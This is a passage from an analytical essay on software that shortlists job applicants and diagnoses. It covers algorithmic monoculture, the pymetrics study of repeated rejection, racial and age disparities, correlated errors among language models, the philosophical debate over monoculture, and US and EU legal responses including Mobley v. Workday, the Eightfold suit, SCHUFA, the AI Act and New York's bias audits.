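The blood clot stays on the list although the model gives heart failure almost four times the probability. The doctor may have noticed something that is not in the data, such as a swollen leg, and the lower cutoff gives weight to her suspicion.

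To set the cutoffs, the hospital divides past cases by whether the doctor's list contained the true diagnosis. Suppose her lists contain it 80% of the time, and the hospital lets the software remove at most 5% of the true diagnoses she found but requires it to add at least 70% of those she missed. The final lists then contain the true diagnosis in at least 90% of cases (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%). The cutoff for adding diagnoses depends on the cases she missed, so there is little data for setting it when the doctor is very good. In this example, 100 past cases would provide only 20.

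Doctors may also change their habits once they know the software will edit their lists. A doctor might stop listing obvious diagnoses because the software always adds them, so past cases would no longer resemble new ones. Noorani and colleagues therefore offer a second version that adjusts after every case. For example, when the software removes a correct diagnosis from the doctor's list, it lowers the probability threshold for keeping her later suggestions. In tests on images, numerical predictions and written medical cases, the combined lists contained the right answer more often than lists from the expert or the software alone, or were shorter, or both.

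This arrangement deals with errors of omission better than a finished shortlist does, because the doctor has to think of possibilities before the software's suggestions limit what she considers. It relies on her being able to name likely diagnoses from memory, but a recruiter cannot name the best of 1,000 strangers before reading their applications. She could add people she already knows of, such as former colleagues or applicants who came close last time. That would protect those people from the software's mistakes, but it would favour applicants with connections over everyone else.

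## When many decision-makers use the same algorithm

If one employer's software leaves a good applicant off the shortlist, the applicant can usually apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same software. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy an entire crop if all the plants are alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) modelled this situation.

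The main worry is systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to turns them down. Suppose two employers each reject 41.8% of applicants, the average for the vendor pymetrics. If their decisions are independent, both reject 0.418 × 0.418, or 17.5%, of the people who apply to both. If they use the same model and cutoff, they reject the same people, so 41.8% are turned down by both.

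Most real cases fall between these extremes, because employers often use different models with parts in common. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that outcomes become more alike as systems share more components, such as training data. Sharing a vendor is common. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used HireVue's algorithms.

### Four million applications to one vendor

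Bommasani and colleagues were the first to follow the same applicants across many employers that used one vendor's software. Their data from the vendor, pymetrics, covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions.

Pymetrics trains models to score job applicants on how they play online games. Each model's positive examples are at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role, and its negative examples are random profiles from the pymetrics database. The model therefore learns what distinguishes the chosen employees from people in general. The training data includes no examples of people who took the job and did it badly.

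Although employers choose their own positive examples, their models have a lot in common. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who plays badly once because they were distracted may have those results count in every application for most of a year. Also, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that used the same model.

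To measure how far the rejections overlapped, Bommasani and colleagues compared them with a baseline of independence. For someone who applies to *k* positions, the baseline chance of rejection from all of them is

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

where *s* is the share of applicants that each position's model recommends. This is the chance that *k* different people, picked at random from the applicants to each position, would all fail.

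However many positions people applied to, more of them received no recommendation than the baseline predicts. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received none, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. The second figure is striking, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The evidence for smaller numbers of applications is much stronger, since nearly 36,000 people applied to four. The data contain no second decision about the 84% of applicants who applied to only one pymetrics position.

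### Why independence is a demanding baseline

Employers can reject many of the same applicants even if they share nothing, because some applicants are better than others. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and every employer judges them separately, rejecting 20% of the strong and 63.6% of the weak. Each employer still rejects 41.8% of applicants overall, but the weak applicants receive most of the rejections.

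| Positions applied to | Rejected everywhere, if all applicants are alike | Rejected everywhere, if half are strong and half weak | Rejected everywhere in the pymetrics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 4% |

The strengths in this example are invented, and a different mix could produce higher or lower rates. The example still shows that part of the excess could reflect real differences between applicants, which Bommasani and colleagues could not measure. People who succeed may also stop applying, which would make those who reach ten applications weaker than average.

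Bommasani and colleagues tried to answer this kind of doubt with data from an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. These companies did not all use the same screening system. Among fictitious applicants with two applications, 58.2% received no reply from either employer, close to the 57.7% expected if employers had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra overlap in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by one vendor.

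The comparison is weaker than it looks. The economists designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make independent employers reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues also had to count similar résumés as one applicant, because the economists generally did not send the same résumé to several jobs. A better comparison would follow real applicants through employers that use unrelated systems.

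### How many applications are enough

Software can score people for jobs they never applied to, so Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Because of changes to the company's systems, results were available for only 939 applicants. The least successful of them was recommended by 52 models, so no one was rejected by every model.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, many of them in distant cities or unrelated fields, so the researchers gave each applicant a more plausible set of options. The set consisted of the models that had screened the applicant, plus any model that had screened someone else who shared one of those models. This raised the average number of options from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each applicant's set and counted how many applicants failed all the models drawn.

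The share of applicants whom no model recommended fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. This is an average, and the least successful applicant would be much worse off. Someone whom only 52 of 495 models recommend would have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation from 25 models chosen at random. A recommendation also only brings an applicant to a recruiter's attention, and the recruiter may interview someone else.

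The simulation includes everyone regardless of their earlier results, so successful people do not drop out of the data. It still cannot distinguish a weak applicant from one whose ability the games measure inaccurately.

### How averages hid racial disparities

American regulators compare how often different groups pass a selection step by using an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

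Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' recommendation rates is evidence of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. The company's researchers had also found no problem in combined figures.

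Figures combined across jobs can hide large differences between racial groups within individual jobs. In the next example, 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black applicants' impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 | 42 | 0.70 |
| Second job | 50 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 110 | 102 | 0.93 |

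The second job makes the total look acceptable but does not help a Black applicant who wants the first. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%), after correcting for the false alarms that so many tests would produce. Without the correction, the figure was 17.6%. The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of applications from Asian applicants.

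These disparities appeared even though the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before use. If the models for the affected positions had recommended Black applicants as often as the most-selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people reported it. They expect this to make the total harm look smaller than it was. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who do not.

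The disparities are a reason to investigate these models, but they do not show that monoculture is the cause. An employer using its own software could have the same problem. Kline and colleagues estimated that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions in their experiment, and those employers did not share a vendor. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them cannot show whether sharing a vendor makes discrimination more common.

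### Different language models, similar rejections

Decision-makers who buy algorithms from different vendors may still make similar decisions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the twentieth power). When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none.

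Some of those résumés were probably poor fits for the job, so not all of the 20% is error. But the models also often made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but if the pattern continues, employers who all switch to the best available model will make more similar decisions.

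*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) investigates when in training this similarity arises. The researchers tested ten open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each model chose between two invented job candidates. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

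Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. It also made the models give more weight to qualifications, which probably explains most of the increase, because models that pick the better candidate will pick the same one. The effect on older candidates is harder to justify. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of those under 40, although the researchers had changed only the graduation date to signal age.

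Each candidate in this test faced a single rival, so "excluded" means that nearly every model preferred the rival. A real applicant would face different rivals at each employer. The age gap is therefore evidence of a shared bias, but the 17.3% is weaker evidence of how many people would be shut out of work.

### The moral objection, premise by premise

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, has developed the main moral objection to monoculture with several co-authors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine it and conclude that it fails. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that modelled the dangers of monoculture. The objection can be set out in four steps:

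1. If employers share an algorithm, a person it rejects for one job will tend to be rejected for the others.
2. More people will therefore be shut out of opportunities altogether than if employers used different algorithms.
3. Being shut out in this way is a serious harm.
4. Employers could reduce the harm at low cost, so the people shut out can reasonably reject the system.

Hedden and Raghavan respond to the first step by arguing that employers compete for the same people, so a candidate rejected by one employer may still be hired by another. Suppose a shared algorithm ranks three candidates A, B and C, and two employers have one job each. The first employer hires A and turns B down. A is no longer available, so the second employer hires B.

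If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, ten people are left without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If each employer instead hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs under separate algorithms, but only because employers would be creating more jobs.

This answer depends on employers filling their vacancies. If they all pursue the same few candidates, some may fail to hire anyone, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that such congestion could matter. They leave out the costs of a longer job search, such as lost wages. But overlapping rejections alone do not show that monoculture raises unemployment, so critics who claim it does need evidence of a further effect, such as congestion.

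The third step depends on what people are shut out of. Creel focuses on consideration by a human, which applicants lose when software screens them out before a recruiter reads their application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this matters little to a person who would not have got the job anyway. They concede that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, and that some people may value being considered for its own sake.

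Creel favours having each employer independently add some randomness to its shortlisting. If ten employers each gave an applicant just below the cutoff a one-in-three chance of reaching a recruiter, she would have a 98% chance of reaching at least one. This would be cheap, but it wouldn't help people far below the cutoff unless the lottery included them. It would also leave the number of jobs unchanged, so it addresses the complaint that applicants are denied consideration better than the complaint that they are left unemployed.

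### Who is left out, and for how long

Even if the number of people without work stays the same, monoculture could change who they are. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a person can be every employer's second choice and still get no job, if each employer has a different first choice. They use this to show a mistake in the argument that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole group because one biased algorithm is enough, whereas 90 employers with separate algorithms would all have to use biased ones.

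Whether a group is at greater risk when decision-makers share one algorithm or use different ones depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each algorithm would rank some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded, while using several might let some of its members through. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one cannot exclude an entire group, but using a mixture could do so by chance.

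The objection is stronger when the same people are rejected repeatedly. Suppose the 100 people compete for the 90 jobs every year for a decade. If the same ten lose each time, they are out of work for the whole decade. If the losses rotate evenly, everyone is out of work for one year. Ten people are unemployed each year in both cases, but the worst-off people fare much worse in the first.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would change its ranking as people gained experience or qualifications. They add that separate algorithms could also keep rejecting the same people, especially if together they assessed quality accurately. This reply is good when the ranking is right, but less convincing when a shared algorithm undervalues something applicants cannot easily change, such as their age. Repeated rejection would then not be evidence of low ability, and employers who did not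 share an algorithm might not all make the same mistake.

The pymetrics data are most relevant to the first step. They show that one vendor's models reject the same applicants more often than independent decisions would, at least when the software decides whom a recruiter is likely to consider. Hedden and Raghavan's point about employers moving down a shared ranking does not apply at this stage, because the usual cutoff is a fixed score of 0.5. The 330-day rule can also contribute to repeated rejection, because applicants cannot improve the results that every model uses during that time.

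The data end with the software's recommendation, so they cannot be used to test the second step. Bommasani and colleagues do not know whom the employers hired, and someone rejected for every pymetrics position may have found work with an employer that used something else. The data also contain no measure of job performance, so they do not show how many of the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. Systemic rejection is easier to defend if those applicants were unsuitable for every job they sought. Finally, pymetrics uses games to assess applicants and may not be typical of vendors that screen résumés.

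Both sides can therefore be right about what they studied, because one vendor's algorithm can keep some people from ever reaching a recruiter without increasing the total number of unemployed people.

### Whether monoculture makes worse choices

Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously: employers who share an algorithm also share its mistakes. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two employers take turns to hire, and each can use its own judgement or a more accurate shared ranking. Under some conditions, each employer does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet they hire better people on average if both use their own judgement, because two independent judgements contain more information than one, even if each is a little less accurate.

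The size of the possible loss is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a market where employers choose their own sources of advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such a market. According to Hedden and Raghavan, who describe a general version of the result, selfish choices can at worst halve the total value of the hires compared with the best arrangement. Half would still be a large loss, but they say the loss can be much smaller outside contrived cases.

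Kim and colleagues tested some of these predictions by simulating a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers, each with one job. The best applicants were less likely to find work when every employer used the same language model than when employers used different ones. But the employers did best with the latest model from each company. Those models made more similar errors than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy made up for the loss of variety.

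Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more under a shared model, because several employers wanted the same people, who could then choose among offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random. This helps people who lack the time to send many applications, but makes persistence less useful.

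In principle, one algorithm could combine the advantages of many by averaging their scores. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates and found that such an average chose the best people, with separate algorithms a close second and an ordinary shared algorithm third. If ten employers' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.16. But someone would have to collect all ten judgements about every candidate, which is much of the work the software was meant to save. Averaging also helps less if the errors are similar, as those of language models tend to be.

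### Making the failures less alike

A vendor could try to give each client a different model. This need not make the shortlists worse, because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when using different models would prevent them all from failing the same person.

If a model wrongly rejects a qualified applicant because of random choices made during training, training it again on the same data with new random choices can help. But if the data contain nobody like her, every model trained on them may reject her. Suppose one in 1,000 qualified applicants has an unusual background. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody with that background, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance.

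Another method is to train each model on separate data. If a model trained on one sample has a 40% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, two models trained on independent samples of the same size have a 16% chance of both misjudging her, and three have a 6% chance of all doing so. Two or three models need two or three times as much data, which a vendor may not have for an unusual job. Splitting the existing data instead would give each model fewer examples and could make it less accurate.

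Neither method would help a pymetrics applicant who played the games badly on the day, because every model would still use the same poor results. Letting her play again before the 330 days are up would give her a second chance, though people with more time to practise might gain the most.

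## When a shortlist counts as a decision in law

An applicant who suspects that software wrongly kept her off a shortlist can complain about two companies, and each can blame the other. The employer can say that it bought a product it did not design. The vendor can say that its software applies the employer's criteria, that it ranks applicants without rejecting any of them, and that the employer's staff make the decision. If so, the vendor is more like a spreadsheet maker than a recruiter. American judges and European lawmakers have each rejected parts of this defence, but none of the rules they have made or applied requires anyone to count the good candidates a shortlist leaves out.

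### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that used Workday's platform and been rejected every time. His surviving claims are mainly for disparate impact. For these, he has to identify a practice and show that it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, but he does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

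American employment-discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, so Mobley first had to explain why it covered a vendor. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that an agent can be liable in its own right if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates. Workday argued that it only supplied a tool for applying employers' criteria. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Lin held that the complaint plausibly described software that did more than this, because it allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. She also called the distinction between software and human decision-makers artificial.

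Golden (2024) notes that one of the judge's examples of delegation was a rejection email Mobley received at 1:55 in the morning. The timing suggests that no recruiter had just read his application, but it is weaker evidence of what Workday's software did. A hard filter written by the employer, such as one for a missing licence, could trigger the same email at the same hour, and the software would then only be applying the employer's criteria.

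The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had objected that it does not recommend anyone, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised AI-driven job recommendations. She also cited Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares an application with the job advert and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that even if the software cannot reject anyone without the employer's involvement, Mobley's claim is about the software's participation in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection.

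Workday also argued that employers use its features differently and applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin replied that all the applicants share the question of whether the system disadvantages older people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this kind of certification as a low bar. The only direct consequence of certification was a notice inviting people to join the suit.

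Lin let more of the case proceed in June 2026. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Lin ruled California law could cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a sign of disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

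In September the applicants asked for class status on their claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to undo the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a Reuters report published in French by Boursorama, Workday argues that the applicants have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers. It says most of those customers have never used the skills-matching feature. Workday denies discriminating, and says its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously for bias. Lin is due to hold a hearing on class status in March 2027.

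No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far have decided which claims can go forward and who can join them.

Mobley's own record could not show whether the software was biased. An applicant with a 2% chance of being hired each time would have a 13% chance of failing in all of 100 applications, even without any bias. A stronger test would compare how often the software favours older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, using records that Workday and its customers hold.

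A trial could therefore reveal unequal selection rates. It might also expose a poor proxy, because a defendant whose criteria produce unequal rates usually has to justify them, for example by showing that they relate to the job. But disparate impact law does not protect good candidates the software misses for reasons unrelated to a protected trait, such as an unusual résumé layout.

*Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

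### Applicant scores as credit reports

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a suit in January 2026 that does not raise the question of bias. They had applied for jobs through the hiring platform Eightfold and never got an interview. They allege that Eightfold collected data about them from outside sources and gave them match scores from zero to five, and that employers discarded low scorers before anyone read their applications. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the platform also allegedly attached labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

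The two applicants argue that such a score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers background checks. An employer that uses a consumer report must tell the applicant and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and time to respond. The applicants do not have to prove that the scores were biased or inaccurate. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million people could claim $100 million to $1 billion.

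Eightfold denies the allegations and told the press that it does not scrape social media. In its motion to dismiss, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* defends this view, arguing that a database company does not become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in its product.

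The comparison works if Eightfold only processes what applicants and employers give it, but it is much weaker if the company gathers further information itself and sells employers a judgement based on it. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted the law broadly, saying that collecting data on consumers to train a scoring algorithm could be enough to make a company a reporting agency. The bureau has since withdrawn that guidance, but Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) notes that the statute has not changed.

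The case is now in federal court, which cancelled an August hearing and will decide the motion to dismiss from the written arguments. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that the court received the last of these on 9 July and has made no findings. No later ruling has been reported.

If the applicants win, a rejected person could see the data behind her score and correct a wrong job title or a missing qualification. This would help with errors like the misread grades in Thalamus Cortex, which applicants could not see. It would do little for someone whose data are correct but whose experience the model undervalues, and the employer would not learn how many such people it had rejected.

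### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

European data-protection law treats fully and partly automated decisions differently, although Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that they carry many of the same risks of discrimination. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

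In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the reading that a human signature at the end is enough to avoid Article 22, which would have exempted vendors that only rank. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. When the applicant asked about the data behind the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

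The Court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the score was low. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's action counted as the decision, the lender would have to explain the score but might lack the information to do so, and the credit agency that had the information would have no duty to provide it.

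The ruling was about credit, so applying it to hiring is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Suppose an employer's recruiters read every application that scores above a cutoff and almost none below it. The score is one of several considerations for applicants above the cutoff, but it decides the outcome for those below it. The vendor that produced the score may therefore have made an automated decision about the lower-scoring applicants, even though it never sent them a rejection.

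A court or regulator applying this test would have to examine how much recruiters defer to the software. An employer whose recruiters regularly shortlisted people with low scores would have a better defence than one with only a written policy of human review. Article 22 could also help an applicant who asked for a human to reconsider her application. It would not reveal patterns across applicants, because it does not require the vendor or the employer to compare groups or to check the rejected applicants who never complained.

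### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on both the vendor and the employer, so neither can avoid its duties by blaming the other. Its list of high-risk uses covers software for recruiting or selecting people, including software that analyses and filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

Article 6 exempts software on that list that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, even if the vendor describes its shortlist as preparatory. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics, including predictions of performance at work. A program that scores applicants on how well they would do the job would therefore almost certainly not qualify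 for the exemption, though one that translates résumés or sorts them into folders still could.

Vendors of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias and state how accurate the system is. These duties could expose unequal treatment and perhaps a badly chosen label. They may not reveal suitable candidates the system left out, because the Act does not require vendors to report recall, and if accuracy is measured against past hiring decisions, the recruiters' mistakes would be counted as correct.

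Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design the system so that the people overseeing it can override its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Employers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Doctors with AI training still did worse when their chatbot's advice contained errors, so awareness may not be enough. Article 14 does not require a test of how often reviewers follow bad advice. An employer could run one by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations.

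These high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027. An amending law, the 2026 Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026, the date given in older articles.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it could not confirm or refute Mobley's claims about either.

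If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. But few employers shortlist half their applicants, and a gap between the groups that looks small at the median can be much larger among the top scorers. Suppose two groups of 500 people apply for a job, and their scores follow bell curves whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
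|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 270 | 230 | 0.85 |
| Score in the top 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.85, which is above the four-fifths benchmark, but an employer with 50 places would list only two people from Group B for every three from Group A. An audit can also pool several employers' data, which can hide differences between jobs. The law sets no minimum ratio, so even a poor one does not oblige the employer to stop using the tool.

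The audit does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. Software that chose 150 of 1,000 applicants at random would, on average, have impact ratios close to 1 and leave out 85% of the qualified applicants.

Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rate of compliance is unknown because New York City's rules leave out many tools. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that considers the score one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot tell whether the employer really uses the score that way.

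The city's checks have not been thorough either. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the responsible city department had reviewed. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations, while the department had found one problem.

### State rules on hiring tools

California's civil-rights regulations have explicitly covered automated hiring tools since October 2025, and they make it harder for vendors and employers to argue that a person decides. According to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), they apply to any computational process that makes or "facilitates" an employment decision, which would include ranking applicants. Officials investigating a complaint can consider whether anyone tested the tool for bias, so employers have a reason to measure selection rates, but not to find out how many good applicants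 they lost.

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, would have required employers to assess hiring tools for the risk of discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, arguing among other things that it violated the right to free speech, and the court suspended enforcement. In May the state replaced it with a narrower law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, which drops the annual impact assessments and concentrates on notice and disclosure. Notice may help applicants realise that software scored them, but it does not measure the software's errors. Reuters reports that many applicants do not know software scored them, which may explain why so few have sued.

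Other states' rules cover only part of the problem. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, but it does not address whether the software predicts the right thing. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that covers hiring and other employment decisions, but its heaviest duties begin in 2027. California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, which the legislature passed at the end of August 2026, covers dismissal and discipline, so it would not regulate shortlists even if the governor signed it.

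Separate rules from California's privacy agency also take effect on 1 January 2027 and give more weight to human involvement. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can stay outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who carefully reads 150 shortlisted applications could meet all three conditions for those applicants, but probably not for the 850 whose files she never opened.
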